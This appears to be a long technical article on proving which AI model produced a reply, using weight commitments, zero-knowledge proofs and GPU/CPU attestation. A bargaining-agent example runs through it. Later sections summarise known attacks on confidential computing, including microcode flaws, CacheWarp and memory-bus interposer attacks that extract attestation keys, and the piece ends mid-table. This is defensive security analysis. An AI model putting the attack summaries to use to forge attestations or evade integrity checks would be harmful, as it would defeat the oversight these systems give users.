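# Proving which model produced a reply: hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs of inference

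## What does it mean to bind a reply to a model's weights?

Verifiable inference is the attempt to give a person who receives text from an AI model evidence of which model produced it. Most people who use a large language model send text to a company that runs the model and get text back. The model consists of an architecture, the fixed plan of the computation, and its weights, the billions of learned numbers that the plan combines with the incoming text. Running a trained model on an input to produce an output is called inference, and nothing in the output shows which weights were used. Engineers have developed two methods to supply this evidence. In hardware attestation, a chip signs a report of the software and data it loaded, using a key that the chip's maker certifies. In a zero-knowledge proof of inference, the party that runs the model produces a cryptographic proof that weights it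 fixed in advance yield the reply, and the proof reveals nothing about the weights.

Suppose a seller deploys an AI agent to bargain over an item worth 20 to the seller and 100 to the buyer. Any price between the two leaves both better off than no sale. The seller announces that the agent will refuse any price below 80. A buyer who believes this can do no better than pay 80, which gives the seller a gain of 60 and the buyer a gain of 20. A buyer who doubts it may offer 50 and wait, since the seller would rather gain 30 than lose the sale and could quickly switch to an agent that accepts less. So the buyer wants to know whether the agent now replying is the one the seller announced.

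The seller in this case is the principal, the agent is the delegate and the buyer is the counterparty. The provider runs the model and returns its replies, and may be the seller or a cloud company that the seller pays. The buyer is also the verifier, who checks the evidence.

### The claim to be proved

Inference is a calculation, and a short formula describes it:

y = F(W, x, r)

Here y is the reply, F is the architecture together with its rules of arithmetic, and W is the weights. The input x is everything the model reads, including the buyer's message, the earlier turns of the conversation and any system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the provider places before the buyer's message and the buyer does not normally see. The last term, r, is the randomness used to choose tokens, the words or pieces of words that make up the reply. At each step, the model computes a probability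 for every token in its vocabulary and uses a random number to select one.

The buyer wants proof that the seller earlier published a value C that fixes one set of weights W, and that the reply y equals F(W, x, r) for that W and no other.

Solberg (2026) makes nearly the same claim in *Sable*, a proof system for language models, and adds two conditions that close loopholes. First, the provider must not choose r. If an agent turns down an offer of 85 in one run out of twenty, a seller who can redraw r can keep doing so until the agent refuses. In Solberg's scheme, the client sends a nonce, a fresh random value, and the seed for r depends on the nonce, C, the prompt and the sampling settings. Second, there must be a rule for where the reply ends. Otherwise, any opening fragment of a genuine reply would also count as genuine, and a provider could cut "No, not at that price, though I could take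 82" after "price" to remove the concession.

### Hashes, Merkle trees and commitments

The value C relies on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, returns 256 bits. The same data always give the same hash, changing a single bit gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. Anyone who has a file and its published hash can therefore check whether the file has changed.

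One hash over a whole model has a drawback, which is that a verifier needs every weight in order to check any of them. A Merkle tree, a tree of hashes, avoids this. Take a toy model with four weights: 0.12, −0.50, 0.33 and 0.07. The provider hashes each weight, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains:

- h1 = H(0.12), h2 = H(−0.50), h3 = H(0.33), h4 = H(0.07)
- h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4)
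- C = H(h12, h34)

If someone changes the third weight to 0.34, then h3, h34 and C all change. To convince a verifier who holds only C that the third weight is 0.33, the provider sends that number along with h4 and h12. The verifier computes h3, then h34, then the top value, and compares it with C. Four weights require two helper hashes, and 400 billion would require 39. The same method works for other data. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) builds such a tree over the trace, the record of intermediate values from one inference, so that the provider can open a few randomly chosen entries without sending the rest.

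C is a commitment, a short published value that fixes data so that nobody can change them later. Cryptographers call this property binding. A hiding commitment also reveals nothing about the data, but a plain hash tree can reveal them. If each toy weight took up 8 bits, it could have only 256 possible values, and a verifier who received h4 in the exchange above could hash all 256 to find the fourth weight. The usual remedy is to hash the data with a salt, a secret random number that makes such guessing infeasible. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a single-author preprint on proofs for commercial services, salts every leaf of the tree over the trace and uses a separate hiding commitment for the model.

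Leakage from a commitment matters more as proofs accumulate. Solberg's commitment to the weights is a plain Merkle root, and each proof exposes a random sample of encoded weight values. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would let a client reconstruct every weight, so the system currently suits only models whose weights are already public. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with outside collaborators, hides the weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that committing takes about 39 minutes per model, after which one 6.5 MB commitment can be used for roughly 16 million requests.

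### Why a published hash or a signature is not enough

Suppose the seller publishes C for the announced agent and then answers buyers with a different agent. Anyone who checks the original file will find that it still matches C, but the buyer has nothing that links the reply to that file.

A signature does not provide the link either. If the seller signs each reply together with a statement that it came from the model under C, the buyer learns who sent the reply and has evidence for a later dispute, but must still trust the seller that the statement is true. Song dismisses signed receipts because the signer is the party whose cheating they should expose.

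The buyer also has to get C from a trustworthy source. If the seller could give each customer a different C, or issue a new one on the morning of the negotiation, the commitment would not bind the seller to the announcement. Solberg has a registry publish C when the model is released, along with a digest of all the constants the calculation uses besides the weights. The server must never supply either, because its operator could choose values that suit them.

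### Open and closed weights

If the developer has released the weights, the buyer needs to trust the registry very little, because anyone can download the file and recompute C. If the proof system works on a converted copy of the model, the conversion program must also be public, and it must give the same result every time, as Solberg's does. The buyer can also use the weights to run the agent at home, offer it 79 a thousand times and count the refusals.

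With closed weights, the buyer can do none of this. A check against C then shows only that today's reply came from the same weights as every other reply that passed. It doesn't show what those weights do, and the seller could have committed from the start to a model that gives in easily. Solberg's security argument also depends on every committed weight lying within a permitted range. Anyone can confirm this for an open model, but a closed model would need a separate one-time proof.

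The buyer can get from "the same as before" to "refuses anything below 80" only if somebody has observed how the model under C behaves. An auditor could test the agent and publish the results. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a workshop co-hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this as a central use of verifiable inference, because a user could tell whether the running model is the one that third parties evaluated or a modified version to which their results no longer apply. But the auditor needs the same evidence as the buyer. Help Net Security points out that an evaluator who tests a model through an ordinary online service cannot confirm that customers get the same model. Unless the auditor's test replies also verified against C, the buyer cannot be certain that the audit applies to the agent they are dealing with.

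### Which changes matter

Most of the literature considers a provider that wants to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines four substitutions: a smaller model of the same family, such as one with 8 billion weights in place of 70 billion; a model from another family; a copy that stores its numbers in a less precise format; and a fine-tuned variant, which has had further training. Some swaps are not meant to deceive, as when a provider under heavy load sends requests to whichever variant has room. Some are also very hard for outsiders to detect. Classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained to distinguish a model's text from that of its 8-bit copies did about as well as chance, although behavioural tests do better against cruder swaps.

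Song also lists skipping layers, shortening the context, allowing less hidden reasoning and reusing a stored answer to a similar earlier request. A person with access to the server could also alter the reply on its way out, without the involvement of the company that runs the model. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions such insiders as a reason for developers to want verifiable inference for their own protection.

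The seller in the running case has a different temptation. Computing costs little next to the price of the item, so the seller has more to gain by moving the floor of 80. If training put the floor into the weights, a little more training can move it, but the new weights will no longer match C. An adapter can also move the floor, and it is harder to detect. It is a small set of extra numbers that the provider adds to the model's own at run time, so the original file doesn't change and its hash still matches. For a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix of weights, which has about 26 million entries, an adapter might consist of two matrices of 5,120 by 16. Together they hold 163,840 numbers, or 0.6% of the original. The commitment therefore has to cover everything that enters the arithmetic, and the definition of F has to rule out additions that C does not cover.

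If the floor is in the system prompt, the seller can change one line of text without changing any weights. This changes only x, so a proof about W still verifies unless it also binds the hidden prompt.

### Why the same model can give different answers

On real hardware, the same weights, input and randomness do not always produce the same reply. The formula y = F(W, x, r) leaves out this difficulty, which affects every method of verification.

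The cause is rounding after each addition, which computers do because they store fractional numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of significant digits. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives a result that rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding 256 gives 258. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives similar examples for BF16 and for the more precise 32-bit format, where the errors are smaller but still occur.

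An entry in one of a model's matrix products can be the sum of several thousand terms. A GPU, the processor on which most large models run, splits such a sum into pieces, adds up the pieces in parallel and then combines the partial totals. The split depends partly on the chip. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, notes that the matrix unit of Nvidia's A100 adds eight BF16 products to a running total in one step, which is fixed in the hardware. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), other generations of chip round and combine differently, in ways that Nvidia does not officially document. The split also depends on software, because numerical libraries select a routine to fit the shapes of the matrices, and a new version of the library may select a different one.

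Those shapes depend on the batch, the group of requests that a provider processes together. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, the company Thinking Machines Lab identified changes in batch size as the main reason hosted models give varying answers. The batch size changes with the load on the service. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) agrees and uses the same solution, routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Without them, the seller's agent may add its numbers in a different order depending on how many other people are using the service.

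The discrepancies are tiny, but they can change the reply because each token a model picks becomes part of the input for the next. If "80" and "82" are almost equally likely to be the next token, a difference in the last digit of a sum can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the reply. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how small differences pass from layer to layer until they change the output tokens, even when the sampling settings stay fixed.

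Very little of this variation is strictly random. Cankaya repeated inference on identical inputs with the same chip type, software versions, number format, division of work among GPUs and batch size. The results agreed to the last bit, even across different cards of the same type. The exception was a routine in which parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they arrive, and it appeared only with some models in integer formats. The number of other users' requests affected the results, but their content never did. One could therefore write y = F(W, x, r, e), where e stands for the hardware, the software and the batch.

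Researchers deal with e in different ways. Cankaya would record it. Most of e stays the same while a service runs, so the provider would have to log only the batch size, one extra whole number for each pass through the model. Solberg removes e by requiring the provider to serve a version of the model rewritten in whole-number arithmetic. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, provided that nothing overflows. Song keeps the floating-point model and accepts any result within a calculated margin of error, so alterations smaller than the margin also pass. Cankaya considers such margins a weakness because a determined adversary can use them to smuggle out messages or conceal extra computation. Attestation does not face this form of the problem, because the chip reports what it loaded and nobody has to recompute the reply.

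## How does a confidential GPU tie a reply to a hash of the weights?

A confidential GPU can sign a report about itself, but the report covers the chip, its firmware and its security settings, not the model. The GPU would produce the same report whether it was running the agent the seller announced or a retrained one that accepts 50. To tie the weights to the evidence, a program has to check them against a published hash as it loads them and reject them if they don't match. The hardware must also have measured that program, which means recording a hash of it, so that the buyer knows which program did the checking. Hardware can measure firmware and data in the same way, and software that has been measured can record further measurements.

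Confidential GPUs rely on confidential computing, which runs a program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates the program from the machine's operator and can report what it loaded. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists three properties of a TEE: even the operating system cannot reach the program's memory, debugging tools do not work inside, and the hardware can sign a statement of which code is running.

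A language model needs two such chips. The GPU does most of the arithmetic, while the CPU runs a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host cannot read or alter. Intel's technology for this is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's confidential mode requires one of them.

### The key inside the GPU

NVIDIA burns a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, software, firmware and the host system never have access to this key. NVIDIA also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA chip. NVIDIA publishes few specifications, so much of what follows comes from *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), a reconstruction based on patents, presentations, the open part of the driver and experiments on H100 GPUs.

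When the GPU starts, it measures its first piece of loadable firmware and certain security fuses, and derives a second key, the attestation key, from the results. The attestation key signs the reports, and the fused key signs a certificate for the attestation key. A verifier can therefore follow a chain of five certificates from the attestation key, through the fused key and two intermediate authorities, to NVIDIA's root certificate.

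The rest of the GPU's firmware starts in a fixed order. A small security processor on the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on the system processor's firmware and starts that processor only if the signature is valid. The system processor then checks and starts a third processor, which handles much of the work of confidential mode. The details of that last step are not public, and Gu and colleagues can only infer that it resembles the earlier ones.

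Signature checks of this kind block firmware that NVIDIA never approved, but they still accept an old version that NVIDIA signed and later found to be faulty, since its signature is still valid. They also don't show whether confidential mode is on, and an operator with access to the host can change that setting. The buyer needs a report to learn the firmware version and the mode.

Confidential mode also restricts what the host can reach. The GPU blocks direct outside access to a large part of its memory, for example 90%. It also hides most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading all 4.2 million positions in the register window of two H100s, one in normal mode and one in confidential mode. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 positions still returned values. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain their purpose.

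### The session between GPU and virtual machine

The weights and the buyer's messages must travel from the CPU to the GPU over a connection that the operator can tap. The GPU's driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, therefore opens an authenticated session with the GPU's firmware using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a protocol for authenticating hardware devices and agreeing on keys with them. The two sides carry out a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which gives them a shared secret even if an eavesdropper reads their messages (Nertney and Mandakolathur, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, 2025).

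They derive separate keys from this secret for different jobs. Gu and colleagues count 12 keys for commands, faults and other traffic with the GPU's internal processors, and 32 for the eight engines that copy data. Each engine has four keys because traffic in each direction uses one key for ordinary programs and another for the operating system's kernel.

To send a block of weights to the GPU, the virtual machine encrypts the block and places it in ordinary memory that the CPU and GPU can both reach. The GPU fetches the block, checks an authentication tag, decrypts the block and stores it in protected memory. If the operator changes a single bit on the way, the tag no longer matches and the transfer fails. Resending an old block also fails, because both sides keep a counter that is used in the encryption and advances with every message.

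### The GPU's report and the CPU's report

The GPU's report contains 64 records, each with a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also gives the driver and firmware versions. The verifier compares the hashes with the reference manifests for those versions, which are lists of expected measurements that NVIDIA signs and publishes. It also uses NVIDIA's certificate status service to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain. Because the driver supplies some of the certificates and could have been tampered with, the verifier discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy.

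Intel's documentation for its attestation service includes a sample result (Intel, 2026). For each GPU, it shows that the nonce matches, the signature is valid, debugging is off, the certificates are good and the measurements match the manifests for driver 590.48.01. These entries name the chip model, GB100, but no AI model.

The CPU's report supplies part of the missing evidence. When a confidential virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its boot firmware. Hashes of the operating system's kernel, initial files and start-up options are then added, and the processor signs the result with a key that Intel or AMD certifies. The software that will load the language model starts from this base, so evidence about the model can go into the CPU's report, not the GPU's. Intel therefore describes a check of the GPU alone as incomplete.

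There are two ways to combine the reports. In Intel's service, a client in the virtual machine collects evidence from both chips. The service checks the CPU's evidence, forwards the GPU's to NVIDIA's remote attestation service and returns a single signed result, which can cover up to eight GPUs. The other way is to have the virtual machine check the GPUs as it starts. Tinfoil, a company that runs open models in confidential environments, uses boot software that checks every GPU and stops if one fails. A client then needs to verify only the CPU's report, because the measured software would not have started if a GPU had failed the check.

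Both arrangements rely on measured software to connect the chips. Two valid reports with the same nonce show that two genuine chips answered the same challenge, but not that the model ran on the attested GPU. For that, the buyer relies on the code in the virtual machine, which opened the session with the GPU and sends the work there.

### Getting the weights into the chain

The CPU's report describes the virtual machine at launch, before the inference server reads the weights. *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (Tinfoil, 2026) identifies this as the main obstacle. A 140 GB model sits on a disk that the operator controls, and the launch measurement does not cover it. Tinfoil's open-source tool, Modelwrap, solves this by having the hardware measure two small things at launch, the hash that the weights should have and the code that will enforce it.

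Modelwrap downloads one exact version of a model from Hugging Face, where many developers publish their weights, and packs the files into a read-only disk image. It divides the image into blocks of 4,096 bytes and builds a Merkle tree over them. This tree joins hashes in groups of 128, rather than in pairs like the toy tree in the previous section, because 128 hashes of 32 bytes exactly fill one block.

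A 140 GB model has about 34 million blocks. Their hashes fill about 267,000 more blocks, the hashes of those fill 2,087, the next layer fills 17, and the last fits in one block. The hash of that block is the root, which serves as the commitment C. The extra blocks add about 0.8% to the image size, which agrees with Tinfoil's benchmarks.

The CPU's report then has to reflect the root. In Tinfoil's service, a configuration file lists the root and the software to run. The virtual machine's start-up options include a hash of this file, and the CPU's measurement covers those options, so a different root would change the measurement in the report.

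When the inference server requests a block of weights, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity reads the block from the disk, hashes it, and follows the tree up to the root. If the seller has replaced the agent with one that accepts 50, the first altered block gives the wrong hash, and the server receives a read error instead of the data and cannot load the model. The server needs no modification because the operating system does the checking. Android phones have used the same mechanism since 2013 to detect changes to their system files.

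With dm-verity, the server receives the same blocks that passed the check. Checking a signature on the whole file once, before loading, would be simpler, but the operator controls the disk and could present the correct file during the check and a different one afterwards. Once read, the weights stay in the virtual machine's protected memory until the driver sends them to the GPU through the encrypted session.

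In Tinfoil's benchmarks, packing and hashing the 554 GB model Kimi K2 took 13 minutes and 25 seconds, which only has to be done once. Loading a model from a fast drive takes about 80% longer with dm-verity's checks than without them. Once the model is loaded, there is nothing left to check, so dm-verity doesn't slow down the replies.

The root fixes the bytes on the disk, but a server could still convert the weights to a less precise format while loading them, or add an adapter from another source. Neither would cause a read error, so the measurement has to cover the inference program and its settings as well as the root. In Tinfoil's design, the configuration file specifies the software packages and the settings the services start with. The buyer, or someone the buyer trusts, still has to read them and confirm that they leave no way to load an adapter later.

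The method also works for secret weights, because the developer can run Modelwrap privately and publish only the root. The developer can also encrypt the image and release the key only to an environment whose attestation report passes verification, so that Tinfoil cannot read the weights either.

The buyer still needs to learn how secret weights behave, and an audit inside the same kind of environment could show this. Tinfoil (2026) describes such an arrangement, developed with Alejandro Tlaie Boria of Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. The auditor supplies the test and the code to run it, the laboratory supplies the weights, and the auditor receives only the results and proof of what ran. If the evidence from the audit and the negotiation contains the same root, the buyer knows that the auditor tested the weights now in use.

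### Knowing which measurement to expect

A measurement is only a hash, so the buyer also has to know what software it stands for. Publishing the source code is not enough, because the processor measures the finished program, and whoever builds that program from the source could add something. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a build controlled by one party gives the others no assurance. They list three remedies, one of which is a reproducible build, where anyone who starts from the same source gets an identical file. If that isn't possible, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the program with its source, or adopt a program that an independent group has built and vetted.

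If nobody can do that, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the program with its source, or adopt a program that an independent group has built and vetted.

Tinfoil uses reproducible builds and a public log. When it releases a new version, an automated process on the code-hosting site GitHub builds the image and calculates the measurement the image should produce. The process signs this value and adds it to Sigstore's log, where anyone can add entries but nobody can remove them. The client's software compares the measurement in the CPU's report with the value in the log.

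The log guards against a seller secretly preparing a special version of the software for one customer. Such a version would have a different measurement, so the seller would have to record it publicly before the buyer's software accepted it. The log does not show whether the recorded software does what the seller claims, so someone has to read the source code to check.

### From a verified machine to a single reply

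The chain so far shows that a specific machine loaded specific weights. The buyer receives the reply over a network and still needs evidence that it came from that machine.

The link is a pair of keys that the measured software creates inside the confidential virtual machine. The private key, sk, never leaves protected memory. The reports of both Intel and AMD have a 64-byte field that the software may fill as it likes, and the software puts a hash of the public key, pk, there:

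D = H(pk)

The processor signs D along with the measurements. Anyone who checks the report then knows that the owner of pk is the measured software. For each reply, the software signs a statement with the private key:

s = Sign(sk, H(C, x, y, n))

Here C is the root hash of the weights, x is the request, y is the reply and n is a nonce the buyer sent with the message. The statement covers a hidden system prompt only if the software includes the prompt in x.

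The previous section rejected signed replies because the seller, who might be cheating, held the key. Here the seller does not hold the key, sk. Only one program can use it, and the buyer can look up that program's code, which signs a reply only after the model under C has produced it. This argument fails if the operator can extract keys from the hardware.

The nonce lets one report cover many replies. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so it adds no delay to individual requests. The report may be hours old when the buyer sees it, but a signature on a nonce the buyer has just chosen shows that the environment is still running and still has its key. A buyer who wants fresh evidence about the hardware can request a new report that includes a nonce.

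Tinfoil's documentation describes a different link, in which the attested environment creates the key for TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, and the report identifies that key. The client's software sends nothing unless the server uses that key. Browsers cannot make this check, so there the client encrypts the message to another key from the report. Both methods show that the reply comes from the attested environment.

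Only the party that holds the connection can verify it, and in the running case that may be the seller. If the seller's server talks to the attested agent and passes its words on, the buyer sees only text from the seller. A recording of the connection wouldn't prove anything either, because both ends of a TLS connection share the keys that protect its contents, so either could have written the messages. The buyer therefore needs to connect to the environment directly or receive a signed reply.

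### The buyer's checks

Suppose the seller forwards a signed reply with the reports and certificates behind it. The buyer's software would make these checks:

1. The certificates lead to the root certificates of NVIDIA and of Intel or AMD, of which the buyer has independent copies. This stops the seller from imitating a confidential machine in ordinary software.
2. The chip makers have not revoked any of the certificates. This stops the use of a key or firmware version that a maker has withdrawn.
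3. The GPU's measurements match NVIDIA's manifests, confidential mode is on and debugging is off. Otherwise the seller could use a GPU whose memory the host can change. In a design like Tinfoil's, the measured boot software makes this check for the buyer.
4. The CPU's measurement matches the public log entry for source code that the buyer accepts. This rules out an altered inference server, such as one that skips layers, adds an adapter or edits replies before signing them.
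5. The root hash in the measured configuration equals the C that the seller published with the announcement. This catches a smaller model, a less precise copy and a retrained agent with a lower floor.
6. The hash of the public key equals the value in the CPU's report. Without this check, the seller could attach a genuine report to a key made elsewhere.
7. The signature is valid for C, the buyer's own message and the complete reply. This exposes a reply that somebody edited, cut short or took from another conversation.
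8. The signed nonce is the one the buyer just sent. A seller who has since switched agents cannot reuse an answer from the old one.

Even with all eight checks, the seller can rerun the agent with new random choices, because every reply the genuine agent gives to the same message and nonce has a valid signature. The measured software therefore has to derive the random choices from the nonce, as in Solberg's scheme. Even then, a different batch size could change the reply, so the software should also answer each nonce only once.

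### What deployed services attest

Tinfoil's published design contains most of this chain, including the hash of the weights. In its ordinary service, however, the customer's software verifies only a router, which runs in its own confidential environment. The router verifies the machine that runs the model before passing on the request.

The router's code specifies which repository (public code archive) belongs to each model. The router accepts a machine if its measurement matches the latest release in that repository. A new release could therefore contain new weights, and the customer's check of the router would still succeed. The change would appear in the public log, but a customer who cares about one particular C has to look for it. Tinfoil makes this possible by having the router publish the release and measurement it expects for every model, and by identifying in each response the machine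 that produced it.

Other services attest less or give fewer details about what they attest. Phala sells access to models through confidential environments. Its catalogue entry *Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.8* lists a signature, a response ID and an Intel TDX attestation, but does not mention a GPU report or a hash of the weights, or state what the signature covers. Since Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, the attested environment may be a relay that forwards requests to another server. In that case the attestation would describe the relay, and the customer would have no hardware evidence about the model.

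The design by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, has another purpose. Anthropic's two reasons for confidential inference are to protect model weights from theft and to keep users' data private. The program in the confidential environment is a general loader that contains no weights and can run many models. It sends its report, with a temporary public key, to a service that stores the key to the encrypted weights. If the report passes the service's checks, the service encrypts the weights' key so that only this environment can read it.

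This assures the model's owner that the weights go only to approved software. A user who checks the same report learns that the approved loader will handle the data, but not which model it has loaded, because the loader's measurement is the same whichever model it loads. To show the user which model it has loaded, the loader would also have to hash the decrypted weights and include the hash in a signed statement. The paper's design allows this but does not require it.

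NVIDIA's documentation lists three types of confidential computing deployment, which do not all exclude the same parties. Two types, for virtual machines and for containers (packaged applications), isolate the workload from the software that runs the host. The third, for AI laboratories and model providers that rent whole machines, excludes the owner of the building and the hardware, but the tenant's host software and administrators remain trusted. NVIDIA markets this type as a way for laboratories to "operate and verify the environment themselves".

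This may be enough for a laboratory that fears theft by its data centre. But in the running case the tenant is the seller, and the buyer wants protection from the seller's own administrators, who could change the agent after the announcement. The virtual-machine and container types suit this case better, provided the measured software gives the seller no way to log in and change what is running.

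## What has to be trusted when the operator owns the hardware?

Chip makers designed confidential computing for customers who do not trust the company that hosts their data. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes an arrangement in which a cloud company runs the chip, a processor maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. For language models, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) names the cloud provider, cluster administrators and other tenants as the attackers this arrangement should stop. Any of them might steal the model or interfere with its answers.

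Intel and AMD assume an attacker who controls all the software on the host, including the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines. They also encrypt the computer's memory, so that nobody learns much by pulling out a memory module and reading it elsewhere. But *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that both companies explicitly exclude active tampering, such as attaching a device to the wires between the processor and its memory. The exclusion is reasonable in a large data centre, because few people can reach the machines and a cloud company that attacked its own servers would risk far more in lost business than it could gain.

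In the running case, the roles are reversed because the suspect is the seller, who rents or owns the chip. The buyer checks the evidence but may have no dealings with whoever houses the machine. If the seller rents from a large cloud company, the usual assumptions still roughly hold, since the seller cannot touch the hardware and the cloud company has no stake in the item's price. If the machine is in the seller's own office, the buyer has to worry about an attacker with physical access, whom the chip makers exclude from their threat model. The attestation reports look the same in both cases because they cover the chip and the software but not the location.

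A spying host wants to read the customer's secrets, whereas the seller already knows the weights and the system prompt and wants a valid signature on a false statement. The secrets that matter are the signing keys, meaning the chip's attestation keys and the key sk that the measured software uses to sign replies. If any of these keys is in memory, an attack that can only read memory is enough to forge a signature.

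### What the buyer relies on

The buyer relies first on the chip makers' root keys. Anyone who could sign with them could certify a key made on a laptop, and the buyer's software would accept it as if it came from a real confidential machine. Rezabek and colleagues treat the CPU maker's keys as a single root of trust and do not guard against a maker that plants a backdoor, which they describe as the common assumption in the field.

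The buyer also has to trust the GPU's firmware without being able to read it, so a flawed version passes attestation until somebody finds the flaw and NVIDIA withdraws that version. CPUs have had similar problems. According to a chronology on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD processors used an insecure hash to check signatures on microcode, the processor's lowest-level instructions. An attacker could therefore load malicious microcode underneath SEV-SNP.

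The buyer also relies on the CPU to keep the host out of the virtual machine. If this isolation fails, the seller could replace the weights in memory after dm-verity has checked them, without changing the launch measurement. The same chronology lists CacheWarp (2023), the first attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection with software alone, and TDXdown and Heckler (2024), which affected TDX.

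Chip makers respond to failures with updates and revocation, but only after they learn of them. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes that someone must report a compromised machine to the maker, which may then take time to act. A seller who has secretly extracted a key from a machine has no reason to report it, so the certificate stays valid and the buyer's revocation check passes.

The measured software can fail without any fault in the chip. Chrapek and colleagues observe that TDX requires trusting the whole operating system and its services inside the virtual machine, whereas Intel's older SGX can protect a single program with a small support library. A bug that let the seller run commands inside the virtual machine could expose sk, and the report would still list only approved software.

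Finally, the buyer needs correct reference measurements. If the list of accepted values includes a bad entry, the buyer can accept the wrong program even when every signature verifies. Bad entries are hard to rule out when components are closed source. For example, some clouds insert a paravisor, a layer of their own software, beneath the customer's operating system, and outsiders can calculate its expected hash only if its source is open. Rezabek and colleagues cite Microsoft Azure's paravisor, before the open-source OpenHCL, as one whose hash outsiders could not calculate.

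### What outsiders could check in NVIDIA's system

Gu and colleagues could read the code of only one component, the kernel module of NVIDIA's driver. They added recording code to it to follow the commands and keys passing between the virtual machine and the GPU. They could not read the part of the driver through which programs launch their work, so they substituted their own copy of the cryptographic library it uses and recorded which keys it requested.

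Gu and colleagues relied on documents about the GPU's internals that sometimes conflict. NVIDIA's patents describe one security processor as producing the attestation report, while a 2023 conference presentation names another. Gu and colleagues could not determine which is correct but consider the conflict harmless because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. They acknowledge that their account of how the GPU protects the launch of a computation is speculation.

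Most of the weaknesses Gu and colleagues found leak information to the host. The driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but leaves the headers in plain text, and a header can reveal the type of command with high accuracy. They also timed 4,394 transfers between the CPU and the GPU's system processor. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so an observer could learn something about a transfer's size from its duration. These leaks matter to a hospital with patient records, but they don't help a seller forge anything.

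Gu and colleagues describe one possible risk to integrity. The GPU's secure processor can decrypt messages but cannot encrypt them, so it sends task-completion signals unprotected, and the host could alter them. They ask NVIDIA to explain this design, and they disclosed all their findings to the company. None of their experiments forged an attestation report.

### Memory and links in Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

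Hopper GPUs such as the H100 do not encrypt their memory and rely on access controls to keep the host out. Gu and colleagues explain that the memory sits in the same package as the processor, so a physical attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside. NVIDIA's threat model excludes this attack as highly impractical. A CPU's main memory is much easier to reach because it sits on modules that anyone who opens the case can unplug.

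The links between GPUs are more exposed than the memory. A model too large for one GPU runs on several, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink connections. Gu and colleagues, citing an NVIDIA presentation, report that Hopper GPUs send this traffic unencrypted even when several work together in confidential mode. Someone who tapped the links or the switches that join them might be able to read or change the data. A change could alter the seller's reply while the weights, the software and every measurement stayed correct.

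Gu and colleagues did not attempt such an attack, and at the time NVIDIA's software allowed only one confidential GPU per virtual machine. Attestation services now accept several GPUs at once, so a buyer dealing with a large agent on Hopper hardware has reason to ask about the links between the GPUs.

Gu and colleagues expected NVIDIA to add two features in Blackwell, the generation after the H100: NVLink encryption and Trusted I/O, which lets the GPU read a virtual machine's private memory directly over a hardware-encrypted link. They do not mention encryption of the GPU's own memory among the expected changes. They ran all their experiments on H100s, so they did not test either feature in Blackwell or any protection in Rubin, the generation after it. For Blackwell and Rubin, the buyer depends on NVIDIA's statements about which links the hardware encrypts, and needs the attestation report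 to show that the encryption is on.

### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025 two research groups published three attacks on the connection between a server's processor and its memory. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot, so the attacker needs physical access to the machine.

The attacks exploit the way current server processors encrypt memory. As Sakurai explains, the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext until the key changes, so someone who can see the encrypted traffic can recognise repeated values. Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers did not have this weakness. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel gave up the stronger scheme when it raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

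| Attack | Cost of equipment | Processors | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | about $1,000 | 3rd-generation Intel Xeon, with DDR4 memory | SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | under €50 | 3rd-generation Intel Xeon, with DDR4 memory; AMD also issued an advisory | On Intel, read and write access to SGX-protected memory |
| TEE.fail | under $1,000 | 4th- and 5th-generation Intel Xeon, Intel Xeon 6 and AMD Zen 5, with DDR5 memory | Intel attestation keys; signing keys in use inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |

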